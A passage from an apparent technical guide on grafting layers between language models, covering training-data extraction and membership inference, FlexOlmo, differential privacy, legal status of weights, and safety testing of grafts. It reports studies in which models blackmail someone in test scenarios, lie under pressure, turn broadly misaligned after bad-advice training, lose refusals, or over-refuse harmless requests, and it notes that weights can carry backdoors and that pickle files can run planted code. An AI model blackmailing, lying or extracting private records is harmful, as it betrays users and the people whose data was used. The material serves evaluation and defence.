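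Al-Zuraiqi presents sharing a block as a way to protect private data, but reports no test of whether the block reveals any training text.

The claim is true in the limited sense that sharing a block keeps the raw data with their owner, a standard that *MetaMoE* (Jiang, Chen and Pan, 2026) calls *data residency*. But a stranger might still learn something about a particular patient from the weights, and most patients would understand privacy to mean that this can't happen.

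### Extracting training text

A model has *memorised* a passage if someone can reconstruct it by examining the model in any way. *Extraction* means getting the model to produce the passage as output. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured both for 200 books and 14 models with published weights.

They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens. For each passage $z$, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

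$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

This probability is normally tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90 percent would reproduce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts, since $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if $p_z$ was at least 0.1 percent, or one attempt in a thousand. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, $p_z$ reached 35 percent with the 30-billion-weight version of Meta's first Llama model.

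Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter novel's first chapter, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. A low average extraction rate can therefore hide a few documents that are fully exposed, and for a hospital those could be real patients' records.

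Anyone who holds the weights can try to extract training data as many times as they like, with no output filter and nobody watching. Al-Zuraiqi's training recipe may also encourage memorisation, because it trains on only 1,000 passages, five times each.

### Deciding whether a record was in the training set

*Membership inference* is a weaker attack than extraction. The attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. If the model was trained on an HIV clinic's patient records, confirming that a patient's record was included would reveal their diagnosis.

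The simplest version checks how well the model predicts the record, but some text is easy for any model to predict. Better attacks compare the model with a *reference model* that never saw the private data. If the model predicts the record much better than the reference does, the record was probably in the training set.

Researchers often score these attacks by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 over six text collections, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier attack and about 0.6 for attacks without a reference model. On one collection, the new attack identified 19.8 percent of training records while wrongly flagging 1 percent of non-training records.

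How much an attacker learns from the attack depends on how common training records are among the candidates. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training set. At those rates, the attack flags about 20 of the 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so only 17 percent of the people it flags were in the training set. If half of the 10,000 were in the set, that share would be about 95 percent.

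Models seem to be harder to attack after pre-training on a huge corpus. In a preliminary experiment in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), an attack on a model with 140 million weights and 7 million training examples stayed below an AUC of 0.7, even with 256 reference models. The two studies used different models, data and attacks, so the comparison is loose. A donor block trained on a small private dataset is more like the fine-tuned models than the pre-trained one.

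Such a block also comes with a good reference model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses the model from before fine-tuning as the reference, so the attacker trains nothing and runs each record through just two models. Al-Zuraiqi's file identifies the model the block came from. If that model is public, the recipient can download it and make the same comparison.

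### Whether a block leaks without its embedding and output head

A block can't read or write text on its own, but this offers little protection because, with Al-Zuraiqi's procedure, a recipient can rebuild the exact small model that learned the private text by putting the original model's embedding and output head back around the block.

The published procedure changes only the block, so the block contains everything the small model learned in training. There is no obvious reason for the block to leak less training data than a complete model with the same training. This conclusion is based on the design, not on a leakage test.

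A direct copy from a fully fine-tuned donor is different, because it includes only some of the layers that changed. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) studied where models keep facts learned in fine-tuning. They trained four models on facts about invented films, such as which actors starred together. They then ran the original models, swapping in the fine-tuned weights only while the model processed certain words.

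The models recovered nearly all of the new facts when the fine-tuned weights processed just the first actor's name and the last word before the answer, but almost none when those weights processed only the rest of the text. Nief and colleagues traced part of the recall at the last word to the feed-forward parts of the final layers.

A block from the middle of the donor would leave those final layers behind, but it might still carry information that the donor adds when it processes a name. The experiment tested facts rather than exact wording, so it can't show how much verbatim text a middle block would carry. A maker can check by running extraction and membership tests on the finished graft and on the host without the block. Any increase over the host comes from the block or the repair text.

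### FlexOlmo: adding modules without pooling the data

The best-developed scheme for sharing trained parts was designed for this purpose from the start. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe a language model from the Allen Institute for AI to which several data owners can each contribute a module. It is a *mixture of experts*, a model whose layers each have several feed-forward parts side by side, called experts. A small router decides which experts process each token. The scheme works as follows:

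1. The coordinator trains a public model on public text and gives it to every owner. The one in the paper has 7 billion weights and 32 layers, and it trained on 1 trillion tokens.
2. Each owner makes a second copy of every feed-forward part. The owner trains the second copy on private data alongside the frozen original, and also freezes the attention parts.
3. The owner trains a router vector $r_i$, which starts as the average embedding of a sample of the private documents. The router gives expert $i$ a score of $r_i \cdot x + b_i$ for a token's hidden state $x$. The negative number $b_i$ stops private experts from winning too often against experts that they never met in training.
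4. The owner sends the new feed-forward parts and router vectors to the coordinator, who adds them to the model. No one trains on the combined data.
5. As an option, each owner picks public documents that resemble the private ones, and the coordinator uses them to tune the router.

Training each expert alongside the frozen public copy keeps the experts compatible. In a smaller test with four experts, leaving out this joint training reduced the average score from 46.7 to 38.8 and the mathematics score from 51.5 to 19.3. This is more evidence that separately trained parts become incompatible, even when they start from the same weights.

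Shi and colleagues used seven kinds of text, such as news, code and Reddit posts, as stand-ins for private data, and trained one expert on 50 billion tokens of each. The full model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for any one token.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.2 | 1.1 | 42.4 |
| Mathematics expert alone | 53.1 | 15.8 | 41.8 |
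| Best earlier method of combining models | 23.1 | 24.0 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo, router not tuned | 52.1 | 18.6 | 51.3 |
| FlexOlmo, router tuned | 48.5 | 17.2 | 52.4 |

FlexOlmo kept most of the mathematics expert's skill without its weaknesses in other areas. Shi and colleagues report a 41 percent gain over the public model, but the averages in the table give 24 percent. They may have averaged the gains differently.

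In the four-expert test, FlexOlmo, which kept the data apart, scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on the pooled data scored 46.3 with the same amount of compute and moderately higher, 51.5, with twice as much.

### FlexOlmo's leakage test

Shi and colleagues also tested whether a stranger could extract the owners' text. They took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and sampled ten continuations of 256 tokens. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 percent similar to the original.

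| Model | Documents extracted, of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Public model, which had not seen the mathematics data | 10 |
| Mathematics expert alone | 160 |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 70 |

The public model's 10 documents probably have continuations that are easy to guess. To check the method, Shi and colleagues ran the attack on a model trained for 100 epochs on a small dataset, and extracted 60 percent of the dataset.

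The figure of 160 is more relevant for shared weights, because someone who has the FlexOlmo files could change the router to always favour the mathematics expert and might then extract more than 70. Shi and colleagues consider their rates a likely upper bound, because the mathematics set was their smallest and its expert trained on it three times. That bound applies to their own seven datasets. If a hospital trained an expert on far fewer documents, with more passes through them, the extraction rate could be higher.

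Losing 1.6 percent may be acceptable for mathematics web pages, but it clearly isn't for patient records. Shi and colleagues recommend a stronger method, differential privacy, for sensitive data.

The router vectors are another possible leak. Jiang and colleagues argue that FlexOlmo's vectors directly expose the average embedding of the private data. This is too strong, because the vectors only start at that average and then change in training. MetaMoE mixes public documents into the average instead. With $N$ private documents and $m$ public ones, the owner shares

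$$e = \frac{N\mu_{\text{private}} + m\mu_{\text{public}}}{N+m}$$

Jiang and colleagues conclude that nobody can recover $\mu_{\text{private}}$ without knowing $N$. But the equation rearranges to

$$\mu_{\text{private}} = e + \frac{m}{N}\,(e - \mu_{\text{public}})$$

*MetaMoE* uses 500 public documents. If an owner has 50,000 private ones, the second term is only 1 percent of the difference between $e$ and $\mu_{\text{public}}$, so the shared vector is very close to the private average. An average reveals little about any one person, though. The expert's weights are a much bigger risk, and the paper's formal analysis doesn't cover them.

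### What differential privacy guarantees and costs

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained weights. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

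A small $\varepsilon$ means the weights would probably have been much the same without the record. The number $\delta$ allows for a very small chance that the guarantee fails.

Differential privacy limits membership inference. If an attack wrongly flags a share $f$ of records outside the training set, it can catch at most a share $e^{\varepsilon} f + \delta$ of the training records. With $f$ at 1 percent and $\delta$ close to zero, the limit is 2.7 percent for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 7.4 percent for $\varepsilon = 2$. For $\varepsilon = 8$ the formula gives a value above 100 percent, so it sets no limit at that error rate. Practical attacks may catch far fewer records than the limit allows.

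The guarantee holds whatever the recipient does with the block, including grafting, repair and averaging, as long as no one uses the private data again. It is therefore well suited to weights that will be passed among many users.

The guarantee covers whatever the maker counted as one record. If a patient has five records and $\varepsilon$ is 2 for each, $\varepsilon$ for the patient is 10, and $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. A hospital should therefore count all of a patient's data as one record.

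The usual training method computes each record's effect on the weights separately, shrinks any effect above a set limit, and adds random noise to the total. The noise makes the model less accurate, particularly for small datasets and rare conditions, and the separate calculations take more compute. Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-weight model released in 2025, entirely this way, with $\varepsilon = 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and found it roughly as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. Applying the method only to a donor block would leave the public model's abilities intact, but the block would still learn less from the private data.

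### Withdrawing a module and recalling a block

An owner who leaves FlexOlmo can ask the coordinator to delete their expert and its router vectors. The other experts never trained on that owner's data, so the model needs no retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tests.

Shi and colleagues describe this as complete removal of the data, which is not quite true if the router was tuned. Tuning also adjusted the remaining router vectors, using public documents chosen for their resemblance to the private ones. The trace this leaves of the private data is probably faint. The version without tuning avoids it, but its average score is about one point lower.

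FlexOlmo's successors get better results but make withdrawal harder. MetaMoE scored 81.6 on three common-sense tests with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 77.5 for FlexOlmo's method. Its last step trains all the experts together on the public documents, so each expert adapts to the others. *FlexMoRE* (2026) keeps FlexOlmo's separate router vectors and lets an owner contribute a small adapter on the public expert instead of a full-size expert.

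*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to the later stages of training, where models learn to follow instructions, use tools and reason. FlexOlmo's rule of freezing all the shared parts failed there. An expert for tool use scored 20.3 under that rule and 46.4 when its embedding and output head could also change. For reinforcement learning, Morrison and colleagues unfroze the attention parts too, and averaged the different versions when they combined the experts.

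The combined model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything. Replacing one expert hardly affected the other skills. But deleting an expert would leave its owner's contribution in the averaged parts and in the router, which was trained on examples from every domain. Morrison and colleagues wanted to make updates easier and did not set out to guarantee removal.

All of these schemes allow withdrawal only while one organisation controls the weights. The Allen Institute published FlexOlmo's weights, so anyone who downloaded them still has every expert. Similarly, the maker of a copied block can delete the original file and ask recipients to delete their copies, but can't remove the block from their models.

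Removing a grafted block is also harder for a recipient who wants to comply. If the block replaced some of the host's own layers, the recipient needs a copy of the old ones. If the graft went through repair training, the neighbouring layers may have adapted to the block, so it would be better to return to the original host. A recipient who has averaged the block into other weights, or trained another model on its outputs, can't remove its contribution by deleting a separate set of layers.

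### Whether weights contain personal data

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024, which covers when an AI model counts as anonymous. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract those data from it or obtain them through queries, given all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. The Board held that storing numbers instead of text does not by itself make a model anonymous. Authorities decide case by case.

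Such an opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts. Still, a maker in the EU can't assume that a block is free of personal data just because the training records were never shared. If 160 of 10,000 patient records were extractable, the block would probably fail the test, and sharing it would need a legal basis, like any other sharing of personal data.

### Whether weights contain copies of protected works

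*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes two European court rulings from November 2025 that reached opposite conclusions. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, brought by a German music rights society, the Munich Regional Court found that the model behind ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, which had also appeared in its answers. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. The rulings don't necessarily contradict each other, because the cases involved different laws, models and kinds of work.

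Neither ruling has settled the matter. The Munich case was still under appeal at the end of July 2026, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). GEMA had just won a second case in the same court, against the music generator Suno. That judgment bars Suno from reproducing certain songs or training on them without permission, but it is not final either. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons's *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

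American courts have not yet decided whether weights can be a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the related lawsuits, but he and Cooper argue only that this outcome is likely, not that it is good policy. Under this approach, a model could contain an unlawful copy of one novel but no copy of thousands of others in its training set.

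Whether a model contains a copy of a work matters to recipients as well as makers. If it does, downloading the weights makes another copy, even if no one ever asks the model for the text, though American law might still excuse this as fair use. The same reasoning could apply to a block that needs only a public embedding and output head to produce the text, although none of these rulings concerned part of a model. Cooper and colleagues add that courts can order the destruction of infringing copies and might do the same with models. A recipient could then have to give up a graft because of data they never saw.

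## Testing a grafted model for lost abilities and lost safeguards

A recipient who may lawfully use a block still has to find out what it does to the host. Test results for the donor and the host don't show this, because the grafted model is a third, untested model. Few studies have counted refusals after replacing whole layers. In the most direct one, a safety-trained model refused all 100 harmful requests before the replacement, but only 24 or 44 with half of its layers replaced, depending on which half it kept.

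### Why earlier results do not carry over

When a graft replaces layers 8–11 of a host model, the host's layer 12, which was trained on the output of its own layer 11, receives output from a block trained to feed a different layer 12. If the models share a lineage, the new hidden states may differ only slightly from the old ones, but the difference still changes the output of layer 12 and of every layer after it. Tests run on either original model don't cover these changes.

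Refusals are vulnerable because some layers have to detect that a request is harmful and later layers have to turn that information into a refusal. If the connection between them breaks, the model may still detect harmful requests but fail to refuse them. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports something similar in a reasoning model. Pruning the neurons most related to reasoning restored safe behaviour, which suggests that the safeguards were still present but inactive.

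### A test plan

1. Decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, for example two points of general knowledge.
2. Run the host, the donor and the graft on the same questions, with the same prompts, answer length and scoring program. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for finding the final answer in one model's output, and its score on school mathematics went from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.
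3. Run the unchanged host more than once. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed models, repeats the original model's test with other batch sizes and question orders to see how many answers change anyway. Random sampling adds more variation. For the French model of Lasbordes and colleagues, single runs on AIME problems had a standard deviation of 3.9 points, more than the 3.4 points that the graft gained, so they averaged 30 runs.
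4. Count the answers that the graft fixed and the answers that it broke.
5. Repeat the tests with a block of the same length from another position, as Lee and colleagues did for mathematics. If every block lowers refusals by a similar amount, the likely cause is the disruption at the seams. If only the chosen block does, the cause is more likely something that the donor learned.
6. Test what the graft was not meant to change.

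The last step needs several separate tests:

| Area | What to count | Why a test of the target skill misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Harmful help, in the reasoning as well as the answer | Mathematics problems never call for a refusal |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | Needless refusals | A model that refuses everything does perfectly on the row above |
| Honesty | False statements under pressure, on matters the model otherwise gets right | Exam questions give no reason to lie |
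| Language | Answers and reasoning in the user's language | A switch to English can raise accuracy |
| Long conversations | Forgotten instructions, and harmful requests that succeed only after many turns | Benchmark questions usually take one turn |
| Tool use | Calls with a valid format, the right action and the right recipient | A model can describe a task correctly and still write a call that no program can read |

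### A flat average with 200 changed answers

An invented example shows why the fourth step matters. Suppose that a builder puts a reasoning block into a medical model, and that the model answers 730 of 1,000 medical questions correctly both before and after the graft. The counts behind those equal scores could be these:

| | Graft right | Graft wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Host right | 630 | 100 |
| Host wrong | 100 | 170 |

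The graft broke one in seven of the answers that the host had right. The net change and its standard error are

$$\text{change} = \frac{100-100}{1000} = 0, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{100+100}}{1000} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

If we ignored that both models answered the same questions, the standard error would be about 2 points. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation whenever feasible.

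McNemar's test, which compares the numbers of fixed and broken answers, gives a p-value of 1 here, so there is no sign of a change in average accuracy. The two models' true accuracy may still differ, since a small test often fails to detect a real difference, and even equal accuracy would not make them interchangeable.

To show that accuracy is equal within a margin, a builder can check whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the margin. In this case the interval is 0 ± 2.3 points, so even a change of exactly zero fails to establish equality within two points. Singh gives a formula for the number of questions needed. If $p_d$ is the share of answers that the graft fixed or broke and $m$ is the margin, then

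$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m}\right)^2 p_d$$

With $p_d = 0.2$ and $m = 0.02$, the formula gives about 3,090 questions. If the true difference is zero, that many questions gives about a 60 percent chance of passing, not the 80 percent Singh describes, because the measured change has to fall well inside both ends of the margin. Reaching 80 percent takes about 4,280 questions, which the formula gives when 1.282 replaces 0.842. A nonzero true difference would raise the number further, and a one-point margin would require four times as many questions.

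Compressed models often lose about as many correct answers as they gain. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called changes from right to wrong or the reverse "flips" and found them in compressed models whose accuracy had barely changed. Singh later collected 1,707 comparisons from published test records. In 145 of them, the compressed model scored exactly the same as the original. In half of those, at least 7.2 percent of the answers had flipped.

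Some of the 200 changes in the example could be ordinary variation between runs, which a second run of the host would reveal. The builder should then sort the broken answers by subject, because a hospital could probably accept 100 errors scattered across the exam more easily than 100 errors about drug doses.

### What zero failures in 300 prompts can show

Suppose a grafted model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of such a clean result would be

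$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

A model that gives harmful help once in every hundred requests would therefore pass this test about one time in twenty. Turning the calculation around gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably possible, at 95 percent confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

Statistical software may give a slightly higher figure, because the usual 95 percent interval allows for error on both sides. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that computes two such intervals, Clopper–Pearson and Wilson. Their upper limits here are 1.2 and 1.3 percent.

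At a failure rate of 1 percent, 100,000 harmful requests would produce about 1,000 harmful answers. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1 percent, the tester needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure. The prompts have to be separate cases, because 300 rewordings of 30 requests are much weaker evidence than 300 different requests. The limit also applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 63 percent of the time.

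The tester should read any new failures before attributing them to chance, even when there are too few to be statistically significant. For example, if the graft fails on five prompts that the host refused and fixes none of the host's failures, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of $2 \times 0.5^5 \approx 0.06$, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

### Refusals after whole layers change

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) came closest to a direct safety test of layer grafts. They copied weights from RealSafe-R1-7B, a reasoning model with extra safety training, into the 28-layer DeepSeek model it came from. They then tested each combination on 100 harmful requests that RealSafe refused and the DeepSeek model answered, and on 100 harmless requests chosen in a similar way.

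| Copied from the safety-trained model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 8 | 0 |
| First half | 24 | 4 |
| Second half | 44 | 7 |
| All attention parts | 8 | 2 |
| All feed-forward parts | 61 | 33 |

We can also read the two middle rows as tests of replacing half of RealSafe's layers, because a DeepSeek model with the first half of RealSafe's layers is almost the same as RealSafe with its second half replaced. Read this way, the safety-trained model lost 76 or 56 of its 100 refusals, depending on which half was replaced. The two grafted models refused 24 and 44 requests, which add up to 68, so at least 32 requests got a refusal only when both of RealSafe's halves were in place.

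These prompts exaggerate the loss, because Zong and colleagues kept only those on which the two models disagreed. A random sample would include requests that both models refuse. The result still shows that refusals can depend on layers throughout the network.

The best half to keep also differs between models. In a second pair, based on Llama 3.1 8B, the first half carried over refusals for 18 of 30 harmful requests and the second half for none. A builder therefore can't rely on leaving the same part of every host unchanged to protect refusals.

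Adding more safety-trained weights sometimes reduced refusals. On 30 harmful requests, the DeepSeek model refused 24 with RealSafe's feed-forward parts in layers 4–27, but only 19 when it also had those in layers 0–3. Zong and colleagues conclude that the effects of separate blocks don't simply add up. This is plausible, but the size of the drop is uncertain because they had picked the best block at every step using the same 30 requests, which favours the earlier combinations. On 100 requests, refusals fell only from 64 to 61.

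All of these experiments moved safety-trained weights into a model that lacked them. Most builders instead put a short block with a useful skill into a host that already has safeguards. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have counted refusals before and after such a graft, with blocks of equal length from other positions for comparison. Lasbordes and colleagues, for example, scored their grafts on mathematics, science, general knowledge and code. Anyone with a grafted model and a public set of harmful requests could begin to fill this important gap.

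### Reasoning donors need a closer look

Many of the best-tested grafts take their layers from reasoning models, which may have weaker safeguards than their instruction-tuned relatives. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B built from the same base model. On one set of harmful requests, 7.6 percent of the reasoning version's answers were unsafe, compared with 3.9 percent of the instruction-tuned version's. On another set, the figures were 15.3 and 9.8 percent. The two versions had different training data, so the comparison doesn't prove that reasoning caused the difference.

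A second experiment compared Qwen3 models' answers with and without written reasoning, keeping the weights fixed. Turning reasoning on raised the rate of unsafe answers at all four sizes tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the smallest increase, for the 8-billion-weight model, could be due to chance. A graft that makes a host reason at greater length might therefore weaken its safeguards even if the donor learned nothing harmful.

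Latif and colleagues judge the reasoning and the final answer separately, because a model can write out harmful instructions in its reasoning and then refuse. They also record how often a model gives a final answer, since a grafted model that keeps reasoning until it runs out of tokens has not refused.

### What earlier merging work found

People who averaged whole models ran into a similar problem earlier. According to the survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that merging two safety-aligned models could produce a less safe model. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) cites the same work as finding that misalignment passes easily into a merged model. Hammoud and colleagues proposed making safety an explicit goal of the merge, alongside accuracy.

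The merging method also affects how much of a model's safety training survives. *ReasonAny* (2026) combined a reasoning model with a safety-trained one at 14 billion weights and measured harmful behaviour on a scale where lower is safer. The safety-trained model scored 1.10. TIES, a common merging method, raised the score to 2.46, while the paper's own method kept it at 1.10 and preserved nearly all of the reasoning model's mathematics score.

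*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended two instruction-tuned models with their own base models in varying proportions. Safety scores on a test of toxic text fell as the share of base weights grew, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a blend is always at least as safe as the base model. Two tests on two models can't establish that, and the argument wouldn't cover a block grafted from a model outside the blend.

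### Training a belief into the base model

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, move beliefs and values between related models. They call this grafting, although no layers change place. They train a base model on invented documents that present a claim as true or describe a way of behaving, and record the change in its weights, $\Delta$. They then add the change to the finished, instruction-tuned version of the same model:

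$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \theta_{\text{instruct}} + \Delta$$

Training the finished model directly on the documents is the usual shortcut, but it can damage unrelated beliefs. After such training, Qwen3-14B assigned a 55 percent probability to Harry Potter being a real person, compared with 25 percent with the grafted change and 1 percent in the original model.

When the documents taught five false facts, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic sprint title, the grafted model kept almost all of its abilities. It averaged 78.1 on tests of knowledge, following instructions and tool use, compared with 78.9 for the untouched model. Direct training lowered the average to 66.3, even at an early checkpoint where the false beliefs were about as strong as in the grafted model.

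The study also tested refusals, using XSTest, a set of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The table gives the percentage refused.

| Model | Request | Before | Grafted | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, all weights trained | Harmful | 82.2 | 94.2 | 96.8 |
| | Harmless | 5.0 | 31.8 | 47.0 |
| OLMo 3 32B Instruct | Harmful | 87.0 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| | Harmless | 3.2 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
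| Nemotron Super 120B | Harmful | 86.0 | 89.5 | – |
| | Harmless | 3.6 | 6.0 | – |

The grafted Qwen model refused nearly a third of harmless requests, and its score on school mathematics fell from 81.8 to 64.5. A tester who looked only at harmful requests would miss both problems and conclude that every graft made its model safer.

The OLMo graft did little damage, possibly because it barely changed the model. In free-form writing, the grafted model never treated the invented companies and people from the documents as real, while the directly trained model did so 90 percent of the time. A fair comparison of damage needs equally effective grafts, as in the false-facts experiment.

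The Nemotron graft was instead meant to make the model's values safer. The documents described principles for its conduct, and the test put the model in a situation where it could blackmail someone. The ordinary instruction-tuned model blackmailed someone in 37 percent of 400 runs, and the grafted one did so in 1.2 percent. A model trained on the documents before its instruction tuning still did so in 31.5 percent, apparently because the later training had removed most of the effect.

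This large improvement did not extend to honesty, so a good result on one safety test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. On 75 questions from MASK, a test of lying under pressure, the ordinary model lied on 16 (21.3 percent) and the grafted one on 17 (22.7 percent).

A harmful weight change can also go unnoticed when added at its normal size. Nutter and colleagues trained a base model on bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics too. When they added the resulting weight change at that size, 0.13 percent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. At three times the normal size, 15.8 percent were. Direct training on the same data gave 15.0 percent without any scaling.

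An adapter's effect also depends on the host model. *Graft organisms*, the model card for a set of related adapters, reports that an adapter from an early checkpoint of a 7-billion-weight model had essentially no effect on the finished chat model, while one from a later checkpoint worked as well as direct training. Each adapter comes from a single training run, so the pattern is tentative. Still, a recipient who finds nothing wrong in one host should repeat the tests before using the same adapter in another.

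### SafeMERGE: putting safe layers back

Copying weights can also repair a model. Fine-tuning on harmless data such as mathematics problems can weaken refusals. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) restores them by changing only the layers that have drifted away from safe behaviour. It blends LoRA updates, which are small weight changes, rather than swapping whole layers.

The method needs a base model, its safety-aligned version, an adapter trained on the task and a second adapter trained on safe answers to harmful requests. For each layer $i$, it first finds how alignment changed the weights:

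$$V^i = W^i_{\text{aligned}} - W^i_{\text{base}}, \qquad C^i = \frac{V^i (V^i)^\top}{\lVert V^i \rVert_F}$$

Multiplying an update by $C^i$ keeps mainly the part that lies in directions alignment training changed strongly. The method then compares the task update $\Delta W^i_{\text{task}}$ before and after that multiplication:

$$\rho^i = \cos\left(\Delta W^i_{\text{task}},\ C^i \Delta W^i_{\text{task}}\right)$$

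If $\rho^i$ falls below a threshold, which worked best at 0.65 to 0.75, the method treats the layer as unsafe and replaces its update with a blend:

$$\Delta W^i = \alpha\,\Delta W^i_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W^i_{\text{safe}}$$

The table shows results for four models fine-tuned on school mathematics. The figures for harmful answers are the percentage of answers that a safety classifier flagged on the DirectHarm test.

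| Model | Mathematics: original / tuned / repaired | Harmful answers: original / tuned / repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.7 / 27.4 / 27.0 | 5.0 / 27.8 / 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 / 78.2 / 78.5 | 11.3 / 28.3 / 8.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 58.4 / 70.1 / 72.9 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6 / 77.0 / 78.4 | 14.2 / 22.1 / 10.1 |

The repair kept almost all of the mathematics performance and, in three of the four models, reduced harmful answers below their level before fine-tuning. A simpler method, which mixes safety examples into the task data, did equally well on Llama 2, but left the rate of harmful answers 2.4 to 5.5 percentage points higher on the other models. Choosing layers by how much their weights had changed worked badly. On Llama 3.1, it cut the mathematics score to 42.1 and still left 17.4 percent of answers harmful.

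Djuhera and colleagues tested only direct requests, not attempts to trick the model, and their main results include no count of needless refusals. They also seem to have tuned the threshold on the same tests they report, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new prompts. A builder could calculate $\rho^i$ for a whole-layer graft by treating the difference between donor and host weights as the update, but it is unknown whether $\rho^i$ would identify unsafe layers in that case.

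### Restoring old layers

If a harmful update changed only a few known layers, copying those layers back from an earlier checkpoint restores the old model exactly, and comparing the two files can confirm this.

An update that changed every layer is harder to undo by restoring only a few. In the experiment by Zong and colleagues, grafting five layers from the safety-trained model into the unsafe one produced only 8 refusals out of 100. Restoring a few layers also creates a new combination, which needs the same tests as any other graft.

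A little safety training may repair a model better when the damage was accidental. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), harmless fine-tuning on 100 examples weakened two families of models, and 10 safety examples were enough to reduce successful attacks to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Repairs are less dependable against someone who removes safeguards on purpose. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues could restore refusals by supplying hidden states from the clean model, but protecting or repairing one part of the network often failed.

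## Checking a received block for unsafe files and planted behaviour

Opening a block file from a stranger might run a hidden program on the recipient's computer, and the block's weights might contain a backdoor that no file scanner can detect. The recipient should check the file before testing the weights, because testing them requires loading the file.

### Why opening a .pt file can run code

Al-Zuraiqi's procedure saves a block as `donor_layers.pt`. The `.pt` extension indicates a file from PyTorch, the library most researchers use to build and train models. According to the PyTorch manual page *Serialization semantics*, PyTorch saves these files with pickle, Python's built-in tool for storing objects.

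A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the maker saved, and those instructions can import and call functions. Normally these functions rebuild the weights, but a malicious file could call functions that steal passwords during loading, before the recipient runs the model. *BC-Breaking Change*, by the developer mikaylagawarecki, describes how an intern at ByteDance attacked a large training cluster partly by putting such code into checkpoints.

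Since version 2.6, PyTorch has loaded files with `weights_only=True` by default, which allows only the functions and data types that ordinary weights need and blocks all other imports. Some programs still turn this protection off, but a recipient can force it on everywhere by setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`.

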